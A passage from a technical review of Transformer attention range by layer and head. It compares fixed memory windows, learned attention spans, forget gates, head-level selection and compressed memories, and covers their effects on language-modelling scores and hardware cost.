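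The bad scores are more informative because those networks could adapt to their long-range memories throughout training and still could not make full use of them. However, no gradient passes into a Transformer-XL memory. Training can optimise a layer's vectors for use later in the same segment, but not directly for use 2,000 characters later. A network trained with gradients across the whole context might adapt better to an unusual arrangement of memories.

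The data may also favour late layers. Both datasets come from Wikipedia, and a memory of 6,000 characters covers most of an average enwik8 article. Much of the memory's benefit probably comes from helping the model repeat names, technical terms and markup, and a single late lookup is enough to copy a name. Predictions that need an earlier lookup, such as those that combine two distant facts, are probably too rare in an encyclopedia to have much effect on an average over all characters. Later studies of much larger models on other tasks have not always favoured the same layers.

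Finally, the experiment covers very few of the possible designs. If each of 24 layers can have either a long or a short memory, there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, arrangements, and Rae and Razavi trained about a dozen. There is also no reason why all the heads in a layer should need the same range. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already avoided both restrictions by letting each head learn its own span, and the lower layers of their models also learned short spans.

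## Letting each attention head learn how far back it looks

Sukhbaatar and colleagues made each head's attention span a parameter learned along with the other weights. In their 12-layer character model, every head in the lowest five layers ended training with the shortest span available, while a few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters.

### A span that gradients can change

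Gradient descent cannot adjust an ordinary window. A head either sees a position or does not, so a tiny change in the window's length has no effect on the loss. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replaced the sharp edge with a ramp. Each head has a parameter z, somewhere between 0 and a limit S, and a position x characters back gets a mask value of

m_z(x) = min(max((R + z − x) / R, 0), 1)

where R is the width of the ramp, 32 characters in their experiments. The mask is 1 up to distance z, falls in a straight line to 0 at distance z + R, and stays at 0 beyond that. For a head with z = 100, a character 100 positions back has a mask value of 1, a character 116 back has (132 − 116)/32 = 0.5, and a character 132 or more positions back has 0.

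The mask then goes into the softmax. If s(x) is the score between the query and the key x positions back, that position gets the weight

a(x) = m_z(x) exp(s(x)) / Σ m_z(y) exp(s(y))

where the sum runs over all distances y up to S. The mask appears in the denominator too, so the weights still add up to 1. Suppose only two characters matter, one 50 and one 116 positions back, and their scores are equal. Without the mask each would get half the weight. With z = 100 the nearer one gets 1/1.5, or two thirds, and the farther one gets one third.

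The mask rises by 1/R on the ramp for each unit added to z, and a small change in z has no effect on it elsewhere. So at any moment only the 32 or so characters on the ramp influence whether a span grows. If giving them a little more weight would improve the predictions, the gradient lengthens the span.

### The price of a longer span

The training loss has a second term that grows with the spans:

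L = −log P(text) + (λ / M) × Σ zᵢ

The sum covers every head in the model, M is the number of heads per layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each additional character of span adds the same penalty at every depth, and all heads start with the same span, so neither the penalty nor the starting span builds in a difference between layers.

Most of the experiments used λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ and all of them used eight heads per layer, which makes the price 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per character of span. Assuming that the first term is an average over characters, as is usual in training, 1,000 more characters for one head must cut the loss by more than 0.00025 nats to pay for themselves. (A nat is the unit of negative log-likelihood with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

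This penalty is small compared with what a head gains by finding useful text. Suppose three continuations are equally likely and an earlier passage settles which one is right. Finding that passage reduces the loss by ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, so one such success in every 4,400 characters would offset the penalty for 1,000 characters of span. A head that reaches back 6,000 characters, as far as the first mention of Marwick in the ferry story, would need one success in about every 730 characters.

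If all 96 heads of a 12-layer model had spans of 4,096, the penalty would total 0.098 nats, or 0.14 bits per character. That is nearly three times the difference between the best and worst arrangements in Rae and Razavi's validation results.

### Spans in the 12-layer model

Sukhbaatar and colleagues plotted the final span of every head in a 12-layer model with a limit of 4,096 characters. All 40 heads in the lowest five layers were at the minimum of 32, which consists only of the ramp. In the layers above, a few heads had spans exceeding several thousand characters, while others stayed short. Spans tended to be longer in higher layers, but they did not increase steadily from layer to layer.

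With spans this short, the lowest five layers cannot receive distant information indirectly either. Each can move information forward by at most 31 characters, so together they reach back about 155 characters, or roughly 25 words. Anything from further back enters this model at layer 6 or above.

When the limit was 8,192 characters, the average span was only 314 characters in a 12-layer model and 245 in a 24-layer one, both trained on text8. The spans of the 12-layer model's 96 heads therefore added up to about 30,000 characters, so at most seven heads could have had spans of 4,000 or more.

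### Scores and savings

The models predicted text about as well as Transformer-XL, with much less computation:

| Model | Average span, text8 | Parameters (millions) | Operations per character (millions) | Bits per character, text8 | Bits per character, enwik8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 24 layers | 3,800 | 277 | 438 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive span, 24 layers | 245 | 209 | about 180 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
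| Adaptive span, 12 layers | 314 | about 38 | about 42 | 1.11 | 1.02 |

A lead of 0.01 is too small to show which of the two large models is better, because a change of training schedule alone later improved Transformer-XL by that much. The gap was wider among 12-layer models. On enwik8, the 12-layer Transformer-XL scored 1.06 with 64 million operations per character.

Learned spans cut the computation for prediction by up to 70% compared with otherwise similar models whose heads all had the full span. The reduction is largest when the span limit is long, because attention then accounts for most of the computation. In a fixed-span model, attention accounts for 82% of the operations at a span of 8,192, whereas at 256 the feed-forward parts account for 62%. The largest fixed-span model that fitted in memory for training had a span of 2,048. An adaptive model with a limit of 8,192 also fitted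 and took about as long per batch.

These operation counts treat the heads separately, but a layer's memory use depends on its longest head because all its heads read the same stored vectors. One head with a span of 4,000 therefore requires as much storage as eight of them. Computation also depends on the longest head if the software processes a layer's heads together, as it often does. Reductions in memory and computation are therefore surest in the lowest five layers, where every head has a short span.

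A good score does not prove that training found the right span for each head, since many allocations might have done equally well. Zhao (2026) had the same problem with a different method in *Asymmetric Attention Heads*. A controller assigned each head a window of 512 to 4,096 tokens based on statistics of that head's activity. Several versions had a lower validation loss than full attention in single-seed runs, but simpler fixed assignments could be competitive with the controller. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared learned spans with uniform ones but did not try shuffling the learned spans among the heads.

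### Other reasons for a short span

The obvious reading of the result is that low layers have no use for distant characters. The training method leaves room for other explanations.

All spans start at zero and can grow only through the ramp. A head in layer 2 with a span of 100 gets no signal from a name 6,000 characters back, because the mask there is zero. For its span to grow that far, attention at 100 characters, then at 500, then at 2,000 would have to reduce the loss enough to outweigh the constant pull of the penalty. A span that stayed short may have done so because distant text was not useful to the head, or because text at some intermediate distance did not help enough for the span to keep growing. Some heads in the upper layers did develop long spans, so this growth is possible, but a head that receives barely processed letters may gain less from text at the intermediate distances.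 Starting some runs with long spans and letting them shrink would help to separate these explanations, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues do not report such a run.

The penalty also hides small benefits from distant text. Extending all 40 heads in the lowest five layers by 1,000 characters would add 0.01 nats to the loss, or about 0.014 bits per character, which is more than the gap between the large adaptive model and Transformer-XL. If the longer spans improved prediction by slightly less than that, they would still shrink to the minimum. The short spans therefore show only that any benefit from long-range attention in the low layers was too small to offset the penalty.

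When Sukhbaatar and colleagues raised the span limit S to its largest value, 8,192, the spans did not grow past 4,000, so they cut λ, the penalty on span, to a quarter of its value. The averages of 314 and 245 come from runs with this reduced penalty, but the layer-by-layer plot comes from a run with the original one. It is therefore unclear how many of the low layers would stay at the minimum span under a weaker penalty.

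A head with a long span may not use all the text within it. The penalty does limit unused span, because a head's span slowly shrinks if the characters on its ramp don't help. But distant text can help without the head looking anything up. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 4,000 characters produces an average, which can indicate the topic or the kind of markup in use but cannot supply a particular name. A long span is therefore evidence that distant text helped in some way, and finding out how requires looking at the attention weights or intervening on them.

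### Inputs other than characters

If lower layers learn short spans because they combine letters into words, the pattern should weaken when the input consists of larger or more processed units. Researchers soon tried learned spans on several other kinds of input, though mostly in small studies.

The clearest reversal comes from reinforcement learning. In *Adaptive Transformers in RL*, Parker, Kumar and Naderian (2020) trained an agent on a game in which it sees an object in one room, teleports to another, and has to pick the object that does not match. They expected the first layer to handle recent events, such as which room the agent was in, and a higher layer to look back at the first object. But with three layers and a memory of 400 steps, the longest spans were 33 steps in the first layer and 2 in each of the others. The agent's average return was 8.84, against 7.17 for a similar model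 with a fixed memory of 200.

The authors suspect that playing the game did not require the second and third layers at all, in which case their short spans are weak evidence about the effect of depth. The input may also matter. Each frame passed through 15 convolutional layers before it reached the Transformer, so even the first attention layer was comparing processed descriptions of scenes and could reasonably begin by searching through the past. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one game, three layers and 6 million frames of training, compared with 10 billion frames in the work the authors were following.

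In image classification, early layers also learned longer spans, but only slightly. Parker, Kumar and Roussy (2020), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Computer Vision*, let each pixel attend to a square patch of learnable size around it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a four-layer model learned patches 7, 7, 5 and 5 pixels wide. Their ramp was 2 pixels wide, so if z cannot fall below zero, the smallest possible width is 5 and the first two layers had grown by a single ring of pixels. The network also shrinks the image as it passes through the layers, so 5 pixels in a late layer may cover more of the original picture than 7 in an early one. With learned patch sizes, the model classified 68.2% of the images correctly, compared with 70.6% with fixed patches 5 pixels wide.

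Bhargava (2020), in *Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations*, found a pattern closer to the original one in a model that answers questions about pictures. The model has separate stacks for text and images, followed by layers that combine them. During fine-tuning, spans shrank steadily in the separate stacks and grew in intermediate layers where attention covered both kinds of input. Accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 72.4% for ordinary attention. The longer spans come later in the network, but those layers also relate words to image regions, so depth alone may not be the cause. The spans started from random values and could grow to 1,024 positions, far longer than a typical question, though growth beyond the length of the input has no effect.

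Models that read pieces of words rather than characters can also learn short spans. In *EdgeBERT*, Tambe, Hooper and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned one such language model, ALBERT, on four sentence-level tasks. Seven or eight of its 12 heads ended with a span of zero, and the average span was between 11 and 20 tokens out of a possible 128. Accuracy fell by at most 0.56 percentage points. All of ALBERT's layers share one set of weights, and therefore one set of spans, so the results don't show whether spans would differ between low and high layers.

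Experiments in speech recognition suggest that upper layers do not always need distant context. *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers* (2020) replaced the attention in the upper layers of a speech encoder with feed-forward layers, which cannot look at other positions in the recording. Recognition did not get worse and in some cases improved slightly. In the unmodified encoders, attention was more concentrated around the current position in higher layers. This may not apply to text, because speech recognition follows the order of the sounds quite closely and has less need for information such as a name from several pages back.

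These studies count against a general rule that Transformers learn short attention spans in low layers and long ones in high layers. We can't infer much from them about ordinary language models, which take pieces of words as input and are trained on far more text.

### Learned reach without a penalty

The *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) provided a better test, with attention heads that learn how quickly to discount the past. At every token, each head computes a forget gate, a number between 0 and 1. The head multiplies the weight on an earlier token by every gate computed since that token, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With gates of 0.9, the multiplying factor falls below 0.00003 after 100 tokens, while with gates of 0.999 it is still about 0.37 after 1,000. The loss does not penalize looking far back, so a head forgets quickly only if doing so helps prediction, or at least does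 no harm.

*Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses these gates to reduce computation. The method skips tokens that the gates have discounted so heavily that together they could receive no more than 0.0045% of a head's attention. This removed about 70% of the computation in attention with no loss in performance. It also shows which heads give almost no attention to distant text. This evidence is stronger than a learned span because the bound guarantees that the skipped tokens were getting almost no weight.

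In a model with 760 million parameters, 24 layers and a context of 4,000 tokens, most heads fell into two groups. Local heads, the majority, had nearly all their distant computation removed, and global heads had little or none removed. Every head in the first two layers was local. From the third layer on, each layer had roughly the same mix of local and global heads as the whole model.

This supports half of the earlier pattern. The lowest layers stayed local even without a penalty on long reach, so the penalty cannot be the only reason for short spans there. But the local zone covered two of 24 layers, compared with five of 12 in the character model, and reach did not generally increase with depth above it. A shorter local zone would be expected if larger input units leave the lower layers less to assemble. However, the two models also differ in size, training data and mechanism, so the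 units may not be the main cause. A head that forgets slowly may still attend mostly to nearby tokens, so the global heads show only where distant attention remained possible.

### Spans that change with the text

A single span per head has to serve every character, although most characters need very little context. Sukhbaatar and colleagues therefore tried a dynamic version, in which each head computes its span from the vector at the current position:

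z_t = S × σ(v · x_t + b)

Here v and b are learned, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. b starts at −4, which gives spans of about 18 characters when the limit is 1,024. After training, spans lengthened at the beginnings of words and at the joins of compound words, such as before the "l" in "overlook", where the last few letters help least in predicting the next one. The dynamic model, which chooses its span afresh at each character, scored 1.08 bits per character on text8's development set, the same as the ordinary adaptive model, and its average span was longer, at 149 characters compared with 123.

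*LoGo* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea for longer contexts with a simpler choice. In each layer, a learned gate determines whether a token attends only to the last 128 tokens or to the full context as well. Training starts with full attention for every token, rather than with all spans at zero, and then raises a threshold until about half the tokens in each layer qualify for full attention. After training on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, a LoGo model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 65.4 on retrieval tests at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, compared with 58.1 for a model with full attention everywhere and 58.5 for one with full attention in half its layers.

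Full attention was more common at the starts of sentences and in passages that repeated distant text, and less common towards the end of set phrases. Its distribution across layers depended on the material. It was concentrated near the last layer on Wikipedia articles and a long-context collection, but peaked in the first layer on school mathematics problems. On program code, the last layer used it least. These results are hard to reconcile with fixed roles for low and high layers. However, the method gives every layer the same target of using full attention for half of tokens, so a layer that needed distant text for only 5% of tokens would still use full attention for about 50%. The differences between types of text are therefore more informative than the level in any one layer.

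In ordinary full-attention models, how far back heads need to look also depends on the task. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) tested when each head could attend to only a local window and still approximate attention over the whole context well enough. On tests that require searching 8,000 tokens of text, every layer had heads that needed the whole context. Local windows were almost always enough in every layer for questions that did not depend on the context, even though the first layer still spread some attention over the full text.

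## Fixed windows compared with learned spans

Rae and Razavi set the length of each layer's memory by hand, while Sukhbaatar and colleagues learned the span of each attention head during training. Both found that the lowest layers of a character model need little distant text. Rae and Razavi see a trade-off between the two approaches but regard them as complementary. Learned spans are much more flexible, whereas their own experiment allows only two ranges but is easy to interpret because it changes the memory directly.

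### What each method measures

Write L(w, a) for the prediction loss of a network with weights w and an arrangement a of long and short memories. A fixed experiment chooses a, trains the weights and reports approximately

L*(a) = min over w of L(w, a)

The difference between two such scores measures how much worse the network would predict if certain layers had never been able to attend to distant context. Apart from chance, the runs differ only in their memory lengths, so one can interpret the difference without knowing what happens inside the network.

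Training with learned spans adjusts the weights w and the spans z together to reduce the prediction loss L(w, z) plus a penalty of λ/M per character of span. A model with 24 layers and 8 heads per layer has 192 spans. Training produces one set of values for them and does not show how well the network would have done with other spans.

A learned span also reveals less about its head than it seems to. Once training has settled, every head whose span lies between the minimum and the limit satisfies

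−∂L/∂zᵢ = λ / M

because otherwise its span would still be growing or shrinking. One more character of span is therefore worth the same to a head with a span of 4,000 as to a head with a span of 100. The length shows where further reach stops paying for itself, not how much the head contributes.

### The number of arrangements

Each of 24 layers can have a long or a short memory, which gives 2²⁴ possible arrangements. Exactly four layers have long memories in 10,626 of these, and Rae and Razavi tried at most four of those 10,626.

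Validation scores suggest that the value of long-range memory in one layer depends on which other layers have it, because each half of the network can partly compensate for the other. Shortening the lower 12 memories worsened the score by 0.001 bits per character, and shortening the upper 12 worsened it by 0.014. If these effects were additive, shortening all 24 would worsen it by about 0.015, but shortening all except the first layer's worsened it by 0.049. The layers' contributions therefore can't be measured with just 25 training runs, one with every memory long and one with each layer shortened in turn.

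Choosing either a long or a short span for each of 192 heads gives 2¹⁹², or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, possible arrangements, too many to compare by hand. Gradient descent can search an even larger space, with a continuous range of spans, in a single run. It produces one solution, which depends on the penalty, the starting spans and the path that training took.

### How a learned span can mislead

Suppose a head in layer 9 ends training with a span of 4,000 characters. At the usual penalty of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per character of span, this adds 0.001 nats, or 0.0014 bits, to the training loss. The head can keep this span even if distant text improves prediction by only slightly more than that, perhaps by faintly indicating the topic. Shortening the span and retraining the model would then worsen prediction by about 0.0015 bits per character, which is too little to detect with one run per arrangement, even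 though the head would look important on a plot of spans.

A short span can also mislead. Suppose that heads in layers 8 and 10 could each learn to find the earlier mention of Marwick in the ferry story, and that such lookups reduce the average loss by 0.003 nats. The penalty for a span of 6,000 is 0.0015 nats, so a long span in the first head lowers the total loss. Once that head finds the name, a second lookup might reduce the average loss by only another 0.0002 nats, and the penalty would keep the other head's span short. The plot would then show a long-range head in layer 8 and a local head in layer 10, although either could have learned the lookup.

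A fixed-window experiment on layer 8 alone would instead make long-range attention in that layer look useless, because the retrained network could move the lookup to layer 10 and perform almost as well. Together, the two results would suggest that some layer in this part of the network has to fetch the name, but it need not be layer 8.

Which head performs a given function may depend on the random initial weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models repeatedly with different seeds. They used attention weights to match each head to the most similar one in the same layer of the other models. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Deeper models differed more in their middle layers. The residual stream was comparatively stable, which suggests that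 networks can compute similar things while distributing the computation differently among their heads.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) likewise found that heads attending to the previous token formed in different places in different runs of the same model. Neither study measured learned spans, and Bali and colleagues used prompts of at most 50 tokens. Still, a pattern across layers that recurs over several runs is more reliable evidence than the span of any one head.

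### What the hardware can exploit

Short spans in some of a layer's heads may save little, because the layer's longest span determines its storage and often its computation. For a layer with one span of 4,000 and seven of 32, the software computes 4,224 attention scores per character if it handles each head separately, but 32,000 if it handles all eight together and pads them to the longest span.

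The location of the long heads then matters as much as their number. Seven heads with spans of 4,000 require 32,000 scores if they share a layer, but 224,000 if each is in a different layer. The average span over the model is the same in both cases.

Accelerators also process data in blocks, and they work best when neighbouring units have equal amounts of work. *HARD-KV* (2026) describes a practical solution for heads with different cache sizes, which is to give every head as many blocks as the largest one needs. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) makes query heads that share keys and values attend to the same blocks, so that the hardware loads each block only once. Both methods make the work more regular, but the first gives up some of the potential savings, and the second prevents heads that share keys and values from attending to different blocks.

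*Flux Attention* (2026) measured the difference on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing its own method, which restricts whole layers, with PruLong, which restricts individual heads. Both restricted half of their units. These are the results with a context of 256,000 tokens:

| Method | Prefill speed-up | Decode speed-up | Key-value cache (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 28.8 |
| Half of heads restricted | 1.76 | 1.51 | 28.8 |
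| Half of layers restricted | 1.77 | 2.22 | 17.5 |

During decode, the parts of the processor handling restricted heads finished early and sat idle until the others finished. Restricting heads saved no cache memory, while restricting layers saved 39%. The two methods were equally fast in prefill, where computation affects speed more than reading the cache does.

These figures apply to one implementation of head-level attention, and better software could narrow the gap. DuoAttention, for instance, keeps a full cache for retrieval heads and a small one for the rest. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) explains that DuoAttention uses a trained gate to identify the retrieval heads. This is a compromise between fixed windows and learned spans, since training determines which heads get the full cache but there are only two kinds of cache.

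### When a static schedule wins

More flexible attention spans do not guarantee a better model. *Depth-Staggered Fibonacci Spacing for Sparse Attention* (Capps, 2026) trained 16-layer, 60-million-parameter models in which each token attends to a small local window and 15 more distant positions. The distances to these positions follow the Fibonacci sequence, so the gaps between them grow further back. Each layer has a number α that stretches or compresses this spacing.

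Capps compared four ways to set α. The first used 1 in every layer, and the second let training adjust each layer's value from a start of 1. A third raised it in equal steps from 0.5 in the lowest layer to 1.5 in the highest, and the last assigned those same values to the layers in a different order. With a local window of 12, the average perplexities on web text were:

| Setting of α | Perplexity |
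|---|---|
| Rising with depth | 42.08 |
| Same values, reordered | 42.18 |
| Learned | 42.85 |
| 1 in every layer | 43.18 |

Repeated runs of the same design typically differed by 0.1 to 0.2, so the static schedule's lead over the learned one is probably real. The learned version was also about five times slower at inference because its distances were not whole numbers. The software had to interpolate between neighbouring positions and could not use a faster routine. Rounding the distances after training would probably remove most of this slowdown.

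The learned values barely moved from where they started. Capps tested this further with small models that had to retrieve a value planted 200 or 350 tokens back. With four layers all starting at α = 1, the values stayed between 0.96 and 1.01 and the model retrieved nothing. When α started at different values in different layers, accuracy was 88% at 200 tokens but only 17% at 350, so training from equal values had failed to reach a useful arrangement.

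This is a reason for caution about learned attention patterns in general, but it does not show that learned spans fail. Capps's models learned the spacing between the positions they attend to rather than how far back they attend, and Capps notes that the span parameter of Sukhbaatar and colleagues trains without this problem. The static schedule's advantage was also about the same at early and late positions, so better access to distant text probably does not explain it. Reordering the spacing values across layers made no clear difference, which suggests that the advantage came from variety between layers rather than wide spacing at a particular depth.

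### The case for choosing individual heads

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the head is a better unit than the layer. They examined Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers and 448 heads. Layer outputs changed gradually with depth, with no clear boundary at which to switch from one kind of attention to another, but heads within a layer differed sharply.

The researchers measured a head's importance by running the model on two prompts that differed only in the answer to be retrieved. They then replaced the head's output on the first prompt with its output on the second and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They held the outputs of later attention heads fixed, because those heads might otherwise compensate and hide the effect. They also traced heads that contributed indirectly by supplying information to other heads.

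Only 29 heads, or 6.5%, were critical for long-range retrieval, while 407 were replaceable. Ten layers contained both a critical head and several replaceable ones. Limiting the span of every head in such a layer would impair long-range retrieval, while limiting none would waste computation. These mixed layers are stronger evidence for setting spans by head than the gradual change in layer outputs is, because two layers can produce similar outputs while differing in how far back they attend.

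Tan and colleagues then kept full attention in a quarter of the heads and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet, which summarises earlier text in a recurrent state of fixed size. After brief further training, they tested retrieval of a single item:

| Heads that kept full attention | Score at 16K–32K tokens | Score at 64K–256K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same number and positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 |
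| Random across the network | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| Most important in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| Most important in the network | 98.7 | 81.7 |

The choice of heads mattered here, whereas reordering the layers made no difference in Capps's models. A likely reason is that Capps trained each network from scratch, so its layers could adapt to any order. Qwen3 had already learned to retrieve with particular heads, and brief retraining may not be enough to move that ability to other heads. The test also favoured the selected heads somewhat, because Tan and colleagues had measured each head's importance on shorter versions of the same retrieval tasks.

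A version of HydraHead with full attention in one eighth of its heads averaged 54.3 on retrieval, compared with 55.6 for a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers. This comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing heads rather than layers, because the layer-level model also used a different recurrent mechanism. Using fewer full-attention heads does not guarantee a proportionally smaller key-value cache. With full attention in a quarter of its heads, HydraHead needed 35% of the original cache, while the layer-level model needed 25%. In Qwen3, groups of query heads share keys and values, so a group probably has to keep its whole cache if any of its heads has full attention.

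Flexible attention spans can also help when they are chosen for whole layers. *Flux Attention* trains a small router that reads the beginning and end of each prompt and decides which layers use full attention. It restricted more layers for summarization than for questions that required finding a fact. At 256,000 tokens, its retrieval score was 59.4, compared with 30.0 for PruLong's fixed selection of heads and 72.3 for full attention in every layer. Flux Attention selects layers based on the prompt, while PruLong selects heads in advance, so it is unclear from these scores which difference helped.

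The two selections also differ in depth. HydraHead's full-attention heads were mostly in the top ten of 28 layers. In Llama's 32 layers, the router consistently gave full attention to layers 0, 1, 5, 13 and 15 to 17 (counting from zero), all in the lower or middle part. The models differ, and so do the replacements for full attention. A recurrent state can carry some information from the whole text, while a restricted layer in Llama could attend only to the opening tokens and a recent window. Whether a layer needs full attention can therefore depend on what replaces it.

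### Choosing a method

Comparing fixed windows is better than learning spans when the question is about particular layers, such as whether the lower half of a planned model can have short windows. The comparison directly measures the effect on prediction, and repeating it with several seeds can show how much of a difference is due to chance. Giving all heads in a layer the same range also makes the savings easier to achieve on current hardware.

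Learned spans are more useful when a designer does not know which layers need distant text, or whether they need 300 characters of it or 3,000. The designer can then use the spans to choose a simpler arrangement to test. For instance, they could round the spans to a few lengths, give each layer one length, and train new models with those lengths fixed. Comparing these with a control model that has the same lengths assigned to layers at random would test whether it matters which layers get the longer spans. If the control predicted text equally well, the learned pattern would be poor evidence that particular layers need long-range attention.

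For a model that is already trained, interventions on its existing heads or layers are more direct than either method.

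## How well each layer's memories can be compressed

A layer can compress its old activations instead of keeping them at full length or discarding them. Every layer in the Compressive Transformer does this, so researchers can compare compression error across depths. Rae and colleagues found that the first layer's memories compress very well, but saw no clear trend in the layers above it.

### How the Compressive Transformer works

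Each layer has an ordinary memory of n_m vectors, as in Transformer-XL, and a compressed memory of n_cm vectors. The model reads text in segments of n_s tokens. For every segment, each layer goes through the same steps:

1. It attends from the new positions to the compressed memory, the ordinary memory and the segment itself, all in one softmax.
2. It adds the segment's activations to the ordinary memory, which pushes out the n_s oldest vectors.
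3. A compression function, separate for each layer, turns those n_s vectors into n_s / c vectors of the same width, where c is the compression rate.
4. The results enter the compressed memory, and the oldest vectors there drop out for good.

Rae and colleagues give the maximum range of a model with l layers as

l × (n_m + c × n_cm)

while the number of attention scores grows only with n_m + n_cm. The part in brackets is what a single layer can reach directly. Their enwik8 model trained with n_m = 768, n_cm = 1,152 and c = 3, so each layer covered 4,224 earlier characters with 1,920 stored vectors. For testing they raised n_cm to 3,072, which extends the reach to 9,984 characters. The first mention of Marwick in the ferry story, 6,000 characters back, would then be in the compressed part, where each vector stands for three characters. Multiplying by 24 layers gives a nominal reach of about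 240,000 characters.

The model's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.1, compared with 18.1 for the team's own Transformer-XL. The improvement was 2.6% on words that occur more than 10,000 times in the training text and about 20% on words that occur fewer than 100 times. Many rare words are names, which a model can often predict only by finding an earlier mention.

### What compression should preserve

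Training the compression function with the ordinary prediction loss requires gradients over long stretches of text, because a compressed vector may prove useful only much later. Rae and colleagues therefore gave the function a loss of its own, whose gradients do not reach the rest of the network. They tried two versions. The auto-encoding loss measures how well a learned decoder g can rebuild the original vectors:

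‖old memories − g(compressed memories)‖

The attention-reconstruction loss instead compares what the layer's attention would retrieve from each version:

‖A(h, old memories) − A(h, compressed memories)‖

Here h is the layer's current activations, and A(h, M) is the attention output with M as the only memory and position ignored. The compression function may lose anything that the current queries do not retrieve.

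Suppose a layer has three old memories, the numbers 8, 2 and 2, and must compress them into one number. Its queries attend only to the 8. If the decoder can only copy the stored number three times, the auto-encoding loss is lowest when that number is the mean, 4. The attention-reconstruction loss is zero when the stored number is 8, because the layer would have retrieved 8 from the original memories.

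These are the scores on enwik8, each the best of compression rates 2, 3 and 4:

| Compression function | Trained with | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Prediction loss | 0.996 |
| Maximum of each group | No training | 0.986 |
| Convolution | Auto-encoding | 0.984 |
| Mean of each group | No training | 0.982 |
| Keep the most-attended vectors | No training | 0.980 |
| Dilated convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.977 |
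| Convolution | Attention reconstruction | 0.973 |

A convolution here is a learned weighted sum of neighbouring vectors, and a dilated one combines vectors that are further apart. The runs in the first row used half the batch size to make room for longer gradients, so they are not quite comparable with the others. The team's Transformer-XL, which has no compressed memory, also scored 0.984, so adding one trained to preserve everything brought no gain. Attention reconstruction beat auto-encoding by 0.011, the same improvement that a change of training schedule had given on the same data. Still, both functions trained with attention reconstruction did better than all the others, so chance is a less likely explanation.

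### The result by layer

Rae and colleagues plotted the attention-reconstruction loss at each layer of their best models, which had 24 layers for enwik8 and 18 for WikiText-103. The first layer was highly compressible, but the loss followed no consistent trend across the later layers. They had thought that higher layers might be harder to compress because they represent more of the text's meaning.

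Some non-adjacent layers had very similar losses, such as 4 and 6, or 5 and 7. The paper suggests that information travels between them along the residual path. Similar losses are weak evidence for this, since two layers can have the same loss while storing different things.

The loss was about ten times higher for words than for characters. A word carries more information than a letter, so merging three or four words should lose more. However, some of the difference could arise because the loss is an absolute distance between vectors, and two separately trained models may produce attention outputs of different sizes.

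Rae and Razavi later summarised the finding as "the first layers of the model are the most compressible", but only one layer stood out in the 2019 result. The plural could easily lead a reader to take the compression result as confirming the pattern found by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, whose learned spans were short in five layers.

The 2019 paper may have proposed long-range memory for shallow layers partly because the first layer's memories compress well, so a long memory there takes little space. But this does not show that the layer benefits from a long memory.

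### Redundancy and disuse

A low compression loss can mean that neighbouring memories are redundant, so one vector can replace three. It can also mean that the layer retrieves nothing specific from them. If a head spreads its attention evenly over the old memories, its output is the average of their values. Averaging each group of three first and then averaging the results gives the same output, so the loss is zero even if all the stored vectors are different.

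The loss can also be misleadingly high. A head's position encoding may make it favour recent text, but the loss leaves out both position and recent text, so it could be high for memories that the head almost never attends to. And if one layer's attention outputs are twice as large as another's, its loss will be twice as high for the same relative error. Dividing the loss by the size of the output would fix the second problem.

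The first layer's memories seem to compress well because the layer makes little use of them rather than because they are redundant, at least when the tokens are words. These memories are token embeddings, to which attention has not yet added context. On WikiText-103, three neighbouring embeddings represent three words from a vocabulary of 267,000, and are unlikely to be interchangeable. If they still compress well, a likely reason is that the first layer's attention over old text is diffuse, which would fit the short spans that low layers learned in other experiments.

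*InfiniteVGGT* (2026) measured redundancy more directly, though in a model that processes video. It scored how diverse each layer's stored information was. Diversity was high in shallow layers but much lower in the first layer and the deep ones. So the first layer can be unusual for reasons other than disuse, and low redundancy in one layer is little evidence of low redundancy in the next.

One could separate the two explanations in a language model by deleting a layer's old memories in one run and compressing them in another. If deletion worsens prediction but compression does not, the memories are useful but redundant. If neither worsens prediction, the layer does not need them. *RippleKV* (2026) applies part of this idea to current models by giving a larger share of the cache to layers where a disturbance affects the model more.

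### How many entries each layer should keep

In current models, the question of compressibility has become how to divide a limited key-value cache among the layers. A common approach is eviction, which drops the keys and values of tokens that seem unimportant. SnapKV, for example, keeps the same number of tokens in every layer, choosing those that receive the most attention from the end of the prompt.

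Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PyramidKV*, proposed giving lower layers more. They plotted attention in six layers of a Llama model as it answered a question about several documents. Averaged over heads, attention was close to uniform in layer 0. In layers 6 to 18 it fell mostly within the current document, and from layer 24 on it was concentrated on a few tokens. Their method therefore reduces the budget in equal steps from bottom to top. If B is the average number of entries per layer,

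top layer = B / β, bottom layer = 2B − B / β

With β set to 20, an average of 128 entries per layer means about 250 in the bottom layer and 6 in the top one. Every layer also keeps the last eight tokens.

With an average of 64 cache entries, Llama-3-8B scored 34.8 on LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, compared with 33.1 for SnapKV and 41.5 for a full cache. One of the 16 tasks, classifying questions from a few examples, accounts for about 70% of the gain over SnapKV. With 2,048 entries, both methods scored about 41.6 on Mistral 7B.

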